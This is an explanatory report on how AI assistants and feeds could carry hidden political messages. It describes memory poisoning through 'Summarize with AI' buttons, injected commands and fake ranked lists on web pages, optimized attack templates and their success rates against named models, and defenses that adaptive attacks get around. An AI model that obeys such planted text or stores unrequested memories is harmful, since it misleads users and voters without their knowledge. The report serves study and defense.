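# Political propaganda through AI assistants and recommendation systems: how it could scale and how it could be detected

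## How an assistant or a feed can carry a political message

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Recommendation systems choose and order the posts, videos or results that each user sees on social media feeds and similar services. The company that runs an assistant or a feed, called its provider, controls the system's instructions and settings. Voters now get political news through both kinds of system. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that about one American in ten gets news from chatbots.

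Assistants and feeds also attract people who want to influence what users read. Microsoft has found companies planting instructions in assistants' memory so that the assistants will recommend their products. Companies also publish web pages meant for assistants to find. Whether the same methods can carry political messages depends first on where a message can enter an assistant or a feed.

### From a question to an answer

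Suppose a voter types "who is better on housing?" a few weeks before a local election. The question names no candidate and no place, so the assistant has to fill in missing details before it can answer. Its underlying model receives the question as part of one long text whose parts have different authors: standing instructions from the provider, notes about the user, the conversation so far and, often, extracts from web pages.

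The standing instructions are the system prompt, which users usually do not see. Anthropic publishes the one for its own apps. Under *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude should be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics, can give a fair overview of existing positions instead, and may decline to give a one-word answer about a contested figure. The voter with the housing question would therefore probably get a comparison of two platforms rather than a candidate's name. Only the provider, or a developer who builds a separate product on the provider's model, can edit the system prompt, and one changed sentence can affect every conversation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes OpenAI's public rulebook for model behavior, restates the company's pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in OpenAI's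 own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not bind other companies, and outside developers may still steer the point of view of OpenAI's models within safety limits.

An assistant may also use memory, the facts and preferences it stores about a user and consults in later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. For the housing question, memory might supply the city, the fact that the user rents, and perhaps an old complaint about the mayor. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word its web searches, so a stored note can affect which pages come back as well as how the answer uses them. When OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024, ChatGPT relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn memories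 from old conversations without any such request, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes.

Outsiders can't access this store directly, but they can get text into it, for instance by placing the text in a link, document or email that the assistant processes. If the assistant mistakes that text for an instruction from its user, this is called prompt injection. If it then stores a false fact or an instruction that the user did not intend, this is called memory poisoning. The user may have trouble noticing either one. ChatGPT can list the personal context behind an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

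The assistant then often searches the web or a database and bases its answer on what it finds. This step, called retrieval, is the one most open to outsiders, since anyone can publish a web page. Some publishers now write and place web content so that assistants will retrieve, cite or repeat it, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO is most likely to work in a data void, a question on which so little reliable material exists that whoever publishes first supplies the answer. A council candidate's record on housing may be close to a data void. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools would ideally draw on a curated, verified database of policy platforms, and that current tools, which pull data from across the internet, probably benefit the more vocal candidates.

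Providers can also intervene by choosing an assistant's sources. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now answers questions about US voting rules using Democracy Works, an organization that compiles deadlines and polling locations with state and local officials. A question that compares housing policies has no official answer for a provider to supply. A provider's other businesses may also affect which sources its assistant cites. When de la Fuente and colleagues compared six models, only Meta's Muse Spark tended to cite social media, mostly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. They found no clear link between those citations and wrong answers.

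All of this text goes to a model that the provider has already trained, first on a large body of text and then in post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Training affects what the model associates with rent control or zoning, and how much weight it gives a system prompt relative to a user's request or a sentence on a web page. OpenAI wants its models to follow a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by where they come from. Text on a retrieved page should have no authority in that ranking, but in a successful prompt injection the model follows instructions in that text anyway. The provider controls training directly, while outsiders can try to influence it by publishing text that later enters the training data.

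The voter ends up seeing a few paragraphs in an even tone, perhaps with links, which are a weaker safeguard than they seem. In October 2026 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, repeated a false accusation of sexual abuse against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas. The pages it cited did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

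### From a post to a feed

A feed selects from other people's posts instead of writing an answer, and the posters' names usually stay attached. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a four-step process for recommending posts from accounts that a user may not follow. The system first gathers a portion of the public posts on Facebook, leaving out those that break its rules. It then looks at signals, such as how the user has engaged with similar content. From these it predicts what the user will do, such as how long they will watch a short video attacking a candidate's housing record and whether they will share it. Finally, it ranks the posts. For posts from friends and followed pages, Meta describes a similar process with thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models, which feed into a "relevance score" for each post.

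X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, where posts reach users in much the same way. One component collects recent posts from accounts that the user follows, and another searches all of X for posts that resemble the user's past interests. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked authors. A model then estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, or block its author, and a weighted sum of those estimates sets the order. A last filter removes spam and violent content.

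An outsider can influence this path by creating a post, having many accounts repeat it, and faking the likes, shares and viewing time that the system uses to predict interest. Meta publishes less about the signals it uses to identify problematic posts, to avoid helping people who would abuse them. The provider can intervene more directly, by setting the filters and weights or by moving a whole category up or down in the ranking. Meta continues to test and refine how it shows political content. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking and relies on its model to determine relevance, but someone at the company still has to decide how much weight a reply gets relative to a block.

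### What counts as propaganda

Propaganda here means messages placed on behalf of a political interest to shape opinion, with the interest or the placement hidden from the audience. Such messages can be true or false. If a voter reads that one candidate has the better housing plan, the sentence may be propaganda, a mistake, an unintended bias, or a fair report of what the candidate's own website claims. The voter cannot tell which from the wording alone and would need to know something about how the sentence got there.

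AI assistants make enough mistakes about elections that these first need to be distinguished from propaganda. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues at the US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies online manipulation, asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions about matters such as registration, identification and mail-in ballots, and analysts checked the replies against official sources. In English, 29 percent of those replies were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, and the researchers judged that 12 percent could meaningfully mislead a voter. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, and DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past election cycles in a fifth of its English answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent of its answers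 accurate and complete.

The 12 percent may be an undercount because it excludes answers coded as incomplete, a label reserved for omissions that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. But it may also overstate the problem, because the researchers deliberately picked states with changing rules or a history of controversy. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

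These errors can occur without anyone intending them. States United's *AI and Elections* points to election rules that differ by state, county and even precinct and change with every election cycle, so an assistant that finds an old page can easily return an old deadline. The same six models also refuted false claims at high rates when the researchers built such claims into leading questions, and no model affirmed them more than 4 percent of the time in English, which is the opposite of what someone steering the models toward election falsehoods would want. Unintentional errors can still affect some groups more than others. The share of accurate and complete answers dropped from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish.

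Unintended bias is harder to separate from propaganda, because it does favor a side. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that popular chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favor certain parties when asked whom users should vote for. A provider could have arranged this, but it could also have happened by accident, since OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that its own rulebook forbids. The advantage that Velez expects for vocal candidates could likewise arise without anyone planning it, because there is more text about some people than about others. Studies that count bias together with error produce very large numbers, but these don't measure propaganda, and neither do error rates alone. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes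 a test by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error.

Open campaigning, like propaganda, is meant to change minds, but it doesn't conceal who is behind it. Examples include a candidate's website, a labeled advertisement and a chatbot that carries the campaign's name. Assistants can make this distinction less clear. If a campaign publishes a page on housing under its own name, an assistant may repeat the page's claims without naming the campaign. The page is open campaigning, but whether the assistant's answer is propaganda depends on whether the campaign wanted the attribution to be lost, which is often hard to establish.

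The Talarico case fits more than one category for a different reason. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, and other researchers traced the accusation to a fake video from Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group, so the video was clearly propaganda. Google's and Microsoft's assistants repeated the accusation, which looks like an error on the companies' part. Brandt's Council on Foreign Relations article leaves open whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or simply benefited from them.

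### Who can place a message

Companies that sell products control their own websites and the links they offer to users, and they have developed many of the techniques. Campaigns control their own pages, advertising and accounts, and any chatbot they build on a provider's model. States can also use news outlets and networks of fake sites and accounts that they maintain for years, and they can put legal pressure on providers within their reach. Everyone except the provider works from outside the system, supplying text or engagement and hoping that the system picks it up.

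A provider can insert a political message directly, because it writes the system prompt, designs the memory, chooses the search sources, trains the model and sets the ranking weights. It also leaves fewer traces, because it can change an instruction without publishing anything, while an outsider usually needs pages, links or accounts that others can find.

### What is different about an answer

Propagandists have long hidden their authorship. In 2016, Brandt recalls, Russia used a false persona to place articles in real alternative news outlets. In 2020 it recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it sent money to American influencers. Each time, it relied on someone else's audience and credibility. An assistant's reply has a different kind of credibility, which Brandt calls "the authority of an answer rather than a post." The voter has asked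 a question, and the answer comes from a tool that also helps with recipes and tax forms.

How much worse this is than what came before is debatable. In the 2010s, search engines also returned Kremlin propaganda on topics with little coverage. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that he doubts neutral information was ever the norm. Assistants can also stop false stories, and the chatbots in NPR's test correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a year earlier he would have preferred an internet search, but that AI tools are becoming increasingly accurate.

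The more lasting difference is that only the user sees an assistant's answer. More than 850,000 people viewed the Talarico video in its first day, and that visibility also let researchers trace it and X suspend the account. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) describes how assistants' answers can differ from one user to the next. Adam Berinsky, one of the researchers studying those differences, thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias but warns voters against treating AI as a neutral source. A rival campaign can find an attack video and reply to it, but it can't find out what an assistant told one renter about housing unless the renter shares the conversation. Even then, a ChatGPT conversation shared by link leaves out the list of memory sources.

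## Planting memories in an assistant, for products and for politics

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant endorsements of themselves in the memories of other people's AI assistants. Its security researchers reviewed 60 days of links to assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, meant to make an assistant remember a company or its website as a trusted source. The companies included recipe sites, health and financial services, and a security vendor.

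### How the buttons work

The prompts were usually embedded in a button labeled "Summarize with AI." A reader who clicks the button under a blog post expects a summary. The link opens the reader's own assistant, already logged in, and immediately runs a prefilled prompt. The prompt includes a request for a summary, but also instructions to remember the site as an authority on its subject or to cite it in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts contained complete marketing copy, with product features and selling points.

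Most major assistants accept links like these, which have many innocent uses. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), researcher Noam Kochavi said his team had originally been looking for a different attack, in which a link sends an assistant to a malicious website. Many of the links they found were harmless requests for a summary in three bullet points. Then they noticed the word "remember" in a prompt from an education service that looked legitimate. Its website had a separate button for each of the big assistants, so they widened the search beyond Microsoft's Copilot.

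Website owners don't need to know how this works. Microsoft traced the prompts to free, ready-made tools, including a code package called CiteMET and plugins that add the buttons to a site. Their makers advertise them as a growth hack, a way to "build presence in AI memory." In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) compared the practice to search-engine optimization and predicted that it would be big business.

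Microsoft's figures all count attempts. The company gives no success rate and says only that effectiveness varied by assistant and changed as protections improved. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior previously reported in Copilot. The 50 prompts are therefore good evidence that many businesses want to do this and can do it cheaply, but not that it increases sales.

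### Memories that users did not ask for

If a planted memory is stored, the user may not notice it among the others. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory updates from the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who had donated their data in February 2026. For each update, the researchers checked whether the user's preceding message contained a command such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, allowing for misspellings. Only 4.64 percent of the updates followed such a command, and ChatGPT had made the rest on its own.

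Keyword matching would miss requests phrased in unusual words, so the true share of automatic updates may be somewhat lower. The study was also about health privacy, and these memories came from people's own conversations rather than from anyone trying to manipulate them. It is relevant here because people are not used to approving what ChatGPT remembers, so another entry they never asked for would look like the rest. In the researchers' tests, ChatGPT did not always show the notification that memory had changed.

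Microsoft's main advice to users is to look through the saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. This has become harder in ChatGPT since the study, which covers an older version of its memory that kept a list of separate entries. According to Zaman and Hoque, OpenAI had made a "Memory Summary" the default by September 2026, and users no longer see individual entries unless they switch back.

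### Three stages between a planted sentence and a changed answer

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed test of planted memories. It studies an attacker who controls only a document or web page that the user gives to an assistant. The attacker can't see the user's memories or the provider's instructions, and is absent from the later conversation that the memory is meant to affect. The attack changes an answer only if the assistant saves the planted memory, later retrieves it, and then uses it.

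The researchers describe these stages with a few symbols. The planted memory is m, and M is everything the assistant already remembers about the user. U\* is the user's request together with the tampered document, and U′ is the user's question in a later conversation. W is the process that writes memories, R is the process that selects them, and G is the model that generates the answer y. The three conditions are:

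- Written: m ∈ W(U\*, M), which makes the new memory M′ = M ∪ W(U\*, M)
- Retrieved: m ∈ R(U′, M′)
- Used: y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)), and y reflects m

Each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and the attack succeeds only when the product of all three is 1. Over many attempts, the success rate is:

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The attack therefore fails if any one step fails. An assistant may store a false memory and never retrieve it, or retrieve it and give the same answer it would have given anyway.

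To measure the writing stage, the researchers paired 700 documents, such as news articles, court rulings and emails, with memories they wanted to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. The other 200 are less relevant to political messages because they were meant to make an assistant with access to tools do something harmful, such as upload files to a stranger's server. The researchers tried two attacks on six models. The crude attack put the memory inside a fake user review at the end of the document. In the optimized attack, one language model repeatedly proposed new wordings and another criticized the failures, until the process produced a single template that worked for many documents and memories.

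For the later stages, they mixed planted memories with harmless ones and started new conversations of three to six turns. Half of these conversations touched on the planted memory's subject, and half were unrelated to it. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve, and another judged whether the planted one had influenced the answers.

### What the tests found

The table gives results in percent for memories about preferences, beliefs and personal details when the model controls what it stores. The retrieval and use rates are for conversations on a related subject. Each of the last two columns gives the product of the rates for the three stages.

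| Model | Written, crude attack | Written, optimized attack | Retrieved | Used | All stages, crude | All stages, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 2 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 47 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 45 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 64 | 78 |

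For GPT-5.5, the optimized attack gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50 percent. The crude attack gives 0.042 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 2 percent. The whole difference comes from the writing stage, because how a memory got into the store doesn't affect what happens afterward. The attacker's skill makes a large difference against OpenAI's models and Claude, but much less against the other three, where even a fake review often worked.

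Multiplying the stages' rates gives an approximation, because the researchers measured the later stages on a standard set of memories, not on the exact sentences the attack had stored. When they measured the optimized attack from start to finish, GPT-5.5's rate on related questions was 58 percent. They also counted any detectable influence as use. The memory materially shaped the answer in 37 of GPT-5.5's 54 affected conversations, and counting only those lowers the 50 percent figure to about 34 percent.

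The attack almost never worked on unrelated subjects. The retrieval step selected GPT-5.5's planted memory in only 6 percent of those conversations, and GPT-5.5 did not use the memory even when it was available. With this kind of retrieval, the full attack succeeded on unrelated questions no more than 1 percent of the time for any model. According to the researchers, ChatGPT shows the model all of a user's memories at once, which removes the retrieval obstacle. Even then, the highest success rate for any model on unrelated questions was 5 percent.

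The laboratory versions of the assistants were reconstructions, some based on leaked system prompts, so the researchers also tried 25 of the successful attacks on each of four public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These results show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how often ordinary attempts succeed, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not form memories, or that it had saved one when none was visible, which makes its figures in the table less certain than the others.

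How a provider sets up its assistant can matter as much as the model. In one experiment, each model ran with a competitor's system prompt, memory tool and document format. GPT-5.5 stored 97 percent of planted memories, counting both beliefs and harmful actions, in a setup like ChatGPT's, but only 3 percent in one like Claude's. Claude's rate rose from 36 to 77 percent when it ran in the ChatGPT-style setup. A provider could therefore make this attack much harder without training a new model, so figures from May 2026 may already be out of date for any particular product.

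### Defenses, and a gap in them

Pulipaka and colleagues first added a short warning to the system prompt, telling the model not to save memories on a document's instructions. The attack's success rate fell from 89 percent to zero on Gemini, but only from 99.8 to 94.6 percent on GPT-5.5. A longer instruction, which an automated search had refined over many rounds, brought the rate down to about 6 percent or less on all six models. When the attacker could adapt to that instruction, the rate rose again to 15 percent for GPT-5.5, 25 percent for DeepSeek and 65 percent for Kimi. Marking each document as untrusted kept the rate below 5 percent on four of the models, even against an adapted attack, but did little for GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek.

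Scanning each document first with a separate language model worked better. The scanner marks where planted instructions begin and end, so the provider can cut them out and keep the rest. The best scanner, the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B, caught at least 99.9 percent of the tampered documents and located the planted text in more than 95 percent, with no false alarms. A much smaller and cheaper model from the same family caught only 71 percent in the main set of documents. The test used 20 fixed templates, so a scanner might do worse against someone who was trying to get past it. The researchers did not test whether users can protect themselves by reviewing and correcting the assistant's memories.

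All of these defenses separate what the user typed from what a document contains, and a "Summarize with AI" button gets around that by putting its text in the box where the user types. The instruction that worked best in these tests tells the model to honor any memory request the user makes directly, which it must do for the feature to be useful. When the researchers directly asked for the same false or loaded statements they had tried to plant, GPT-5.5 saved 98 percent of them and the six models averaged 90 percent. If an assistant treats a filled-in prompt as the user's own words, the writing stage may be easy even for an amateur. Providers would need to treat prompts that arrive by link differently, for instance by asking the user to confirm before saving anything. Microsoft says it filters known injection patterns and keeps adding protections to Copilot, but it gives no details on links.

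### From products to politics

All of Microsoft's cases involved real businesses promoting themselves. In a hypothetical example, the company describes a user who asks for the day's top stories and gets one outlet's view of everything because the assistant has stored that outlet as the most reliable. When the podcast host asked whether people with social rather than commercial motives might use the method for something worse, Giorgio Severi, a researcher on Microsoft's AI Red Team, answered "Definitely," but this was a prediction.

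A brief web search turned up no case of a campaign, party or state planting memories in assistants. This is weak evidence that there are none, because memories are private and instructions hidden in documents don't appear in links of the kind Microsoft searched for.

The laboratory evidence is more direct, because many of the planted memories in *Hidden in Memory* were political. Of the 700 statements the researchers wrote about users, 132 said the user held a political belief, such as support for a flat tax of 15 percent, and 140 said the user distrusted an opposing view or institution, such as the Federal Reserve's inflation figures. The next table compares political with commercial memories, in percent. The writing rates are much lower than those above because they pool all the attacks, including the crude one, and mostly come from runs with a defense in place. The rates of use combine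 related and unrelated conversations.

| Model | Written: commercial | Written: political | Used: promote a product | Used: smear a competitor | Used: support a belief | Used: discredit a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 34 | 28 | 21 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 44 | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.6 | 16.3 | 51 | 49 | 44 | 42 |
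| Kimi K2.6 | 36.4 | 37.4 | 49 | 33 | 31 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0 | 53.2 | 51 | 42 | 36 | 45 |

Across the six models, the assistants stored 30.9 percent of the political memories and 32.0 percent of the commercial ones, so they do not seem to reject planted memories for being political. The difference appeared later, in how often the models used the memories. On average, they used a memory that promoted a product 41.5 percent of the time, but one that gave the user a political belief only 28 percent of the time. They used memories that discredited a political view about as often as those that smeared a competitor, at 35.7 and 33.8 percent. Each figure for a single model rests on a few dozen conversations, so the averages are more reliable.

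Training for balance may explain part of this gap. A model instructed to be cautious with political opinions, as Claude is, could set out several positions on taxes whatever it believes about the user. The researchers shortened Claude's system prompt to save money, which may have removed some of these instructions. If so, the real product would be more resistant than the tested version. Another, simpler explanation is that someone who asks which mixer to buy wants the name of a mixer, so a favored brand fits easily into the answer, while a question about tax policy can be answered fully without taking a side. Still, 28 percent is a lot of conversations, and the researchers observed that models sometimes adopted the planted memory's framing on policy questions instead of staying neutral.

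They measured changes in the assistant's answers, not in anyone's opinions. A planted belief also influences the user indirectly, because the assistant is trying to please someone it takes for a supporter of the flat tax. A user who actually opposes the flat tax might find the answer odd and discount it. Microsoft's news example, an instruction to trust one outlet above the others, attributes no opinion to the user and would probably be harder to notice. It is also closest to what companies are already doing, and it would apply to every question about the news rather than to a single policy.

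Planting memories should be almost as cheap and easy for a political campaign as for a company. A free plugin works the same way on a campaign's blog as on a recipe site, the reader still needs to click only once, and Kochavi doubts that the practice is currently illegal. A partisan news site might install the buttons just to get more traffic, with political effects that nobody planned. Persistence would also help a campaign, because a memory planted in spring could affect an answer in October. As Severi pointed out on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, the attacker acts once, but the effect can recur. Nobody has shown that planted memories last that long, though. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a new conversation, but not one months later, and providers keep changing how memory works.

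A planted political memory does nothing until the user asks about politics, which is the harder problem for a campaign. Suppose that 10,000 people click a campaign's button, and that one in ten of them later has a single conversation with the assistant on a related subject before election day. The memory would affect about 500 of those 1,000 conversations at the 50 percent success rate for GPT-5.5, and about 20 with the crude attack. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but it is in line with the share of Americans who get any news from chatbots. A software company can profit from a few large contracts, whereas a campaign usually needs thousands of votes by a fixed date. People who click a button on a campaign's website are also likely to be supporters already.

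The links also leave evidence, since each one contains the full text of the instruction and usually the address of the site that benefits. Kochavi said the researchers could see the exact website and article behind every prompt, and Microsoft has published search queries that other organizations can use to look for such links in their own email. Getting caught is a small embarrassment for a recipe site but could become a news story for a candidate. A state that already works through fake websites has less to lose from exposure, but publishing pages that assistants will find and repeat to everyone who asks is easier, and doesn't require each person to click a link.

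## Web pages written for assistants to find, and how campaigns use them

By 2026 several American firms and advocacy groups were offering to help campaigns with generative engine optimization (GEO), which political consultants also call answer engine optimization (AEO). It grew out of the older business of getting websites to the top of Google's results, but it can succeed even if nobody visits the website, as long as an AI assistant's answer repeats the page's claims or names the candidate.

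### How a page gets into an answer

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced this process during the midterm elections. On each of the 18 days before the vote, they asked five AI models the same open-ended question about all 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the models' searches and the sources they cited.

The assistant first turns the voter's question into search queries. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. A page about a candidate's housing policy is therefore more likely to match GPT's searches than Claude's. The page also has to make clear which office and place it concerns. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits young candidates,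 says in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* that a race has to show up as an actual race before a candidate can show up in it.

A search engine then returns a ranked list of pages, and the assistant reads some of them. According to Haines, a page must do well in ordinary search and be readable by software for the assistant to read it. Articles behind a paywall can rank high on Google but rarely appear in chatbots' answers, and local news appears more often than national news. The news outlet NOTUS reported that Run for Something's team found chatbots also tended to leave out publishers that had sued AI companies. These patterns don't hold for every assistant. Miyazaki and Thompson found that Grok relied on The New York Times more than on any other news outlet, even though the Times has a paywall and blocks AI companies' software.

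The assistant cites a handful of the pages it reads. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. Most pairs of models shared less than 10 percent of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. A campaign can work on its own website to influence GPT, but it would probably need favorable news coverage or a good Wikipedia article to influence Claude, and those are harder to arrange.

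Clear organization seems to help at this stage. In a study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, assistants repeatedly cited the issue pages of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because they were detailed and clearly labeled. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that a team paid to promote Israel's views tested pages on a fake AI platform it had built and found that the most successful ones had solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure.

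Finally, the assistant writes its answer, combining what it has kept with what it learned in training. A passage that already answers the voter's question is easy to reuse, so Haines sees campaigns adding question-and-answer sections and replacing brief policy blurbs with much more detailed ones. The source of a claim may disappear at this point, because the assistant can restate one page's opinion in the same tone as the rest of the answer.

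### Two tests of what one page can do

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried this on himself in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he posted a page on his own site about which tech journalists were best at eating hot dogs, and with about 20 minutes of work got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to recognize him as a champion. Google's AI Overview also repeated the made-up claim, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

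Germain had chosen a perfect data void. Gizmodo points out that Google's figures for searches on the topic are a flat line, so his page had no competition. The experiment shows that these assistants would accept an unsupported claim from the one person who stood to gain from it, but not that a single page could change what they report about a governor, whose record hundreds of other pages describe. A first-time school board candidate is much closer to Germain's case, because there are probably few other pages about them.

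In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case, in which an assistant has other real sources to compare. Their examples are tourism questions, such as a request for the five best restaurants in a city. They had two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, search the web for answers, and they saved the pages the models found. Then they edited one page that already mentioned the business they wanted to promote, and gave the model the whole set again in the same order. Because nothing else had changed, they could link any difference in the ranking to the edited page.

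A second language model wrote the edits, and a third read each answer and reported where the business now ranked. This continued until the business came first or 20 attempts had failed. Each trial used one of 23 techniques, which included false claims in the visible text, commands addressed to the model, and additions to parts of the page that people don't normally see. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. When the researchers retried the winning edits in fresh sessions, the edits worked 80.5 percent of the time on average.

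Commands were generally less effective than plain statements that the business ranked first, or ready-made lists with the business at the top. Such a list looks like ordinary web content. A defense that searches pages for hidden instructions could miss a visible claim that one political candidate has the best housing plan, because the claim contains no instruction.

The 80.5 percent success rate applies only when the model has already been given the edited page. Caville and colleagues did not test whether a live search would return that page. If an assistant retrieved it in one conversation out of five, the edit would change about 16 percent of answers. The researchers also cite earlier work in which attacks failed after a search system filtered and reordered the pages, and a benchmark in which one publisher's gains sometimes disappeared when several publishers used the same methods. The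 second finding is especially relevant to elections, where an opponent has a strong incentive to copy those methods. Assistants may also be more careful about ranking candidates than ranking restaurants, although Haines finds them "surprisingly willing" to recommend whom to vote for.

### What firms offered campaigns in 2026

The most ambitious plan to become public came from Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, in a sales pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed to make ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots present Minogue as the preferred choice on key issues. It would create hundreds of policy pages and citations in a form that assistants can easily use, produce material for YouTube and Reddit, and buy placements on reputable websites that the models already cite. Visigent called Reddit "disproportionately weighted in retrieval."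 It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Reuters obtained the presentation and reported on it in October, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*.

Visigent's political fees start at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid media, placements or influencers, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026). Visigent's presentation also listed a success fee of up to $200,000 for a "category win." The firm measured success by "AI recommendation share," or how often chatbots include a candidate in their answers. A firm paid this way earns more when chatbots mention the candidate more often, whether or not their answers are accurate.

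Reuters did not establish that Minogue's campaign accepted the offer, and the campaign did not respond to its questions. Visigent says it has six political campaigns as clients but won't name them. The pitch is therefore better evidence of what consultants are selling than of what Massachusetts voters saw.

CampSight, a tool from Run for Something's political arm, is much cheaper. It costs $9 to $250 a month, with custom rates for statewide and federal races, according to *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息* (尧, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Reuters investigation. By late October, dozens of campaigns were using it, and more than 300 candidates and organizations were on the waiting list. CampSight questions the main chatbots every day through ordinary browser sessions, because answers obtained through developer interfaces can differ from what voters see. It also poses as different kinds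 of voters, such as a single mother concerned about child care or a retiree who depends on Social Security. It then compares the answers with the campaign's website and suggests what to publish or rewrite.

Many of the problems CampSight finds are simple omissions. Amanda Litman, a cofounder of Run for Something, told NOTUS in the story that Stocktonia republished that, for a while, chatbots left out the Democrat when asked about Mississippi's US Senate race. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that chatbots also failed to recognize an election for the board of Denver's transit district. One candidate solved this by getting profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, so that the site would list the race.

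The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from July, describes how a chatbot first recommended Tanya Lakins over her opponent Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for the Missouri legislature, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd cares about small businesses too, but his website hardly showed it. On CampSight's advice, he published a question-and-answer page about himself, and the chatbot began to favor him in the Democratic primary. CampSight had also recommended starting Reddit threads so that chatbots would pick them up.

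Some groups use the same methods against opponents. American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal organization that researches Republican candidates, told NOTUS that in 2025 it began publishing its findings in a form that assistants can search easily. Its president, Pat Dennis, said many others were doing nothing because "nobody has written that playbook yet." Six months before the election, operatives in both parties told NOTUS that they had barely thought about chatbots. When CampSight launched in June, NOTUS found no comparable tool on the right, but Visigent's pitch to a Republican a few months later suggests that any gap was closing.

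### Partisan sites and anonymous comments as sources

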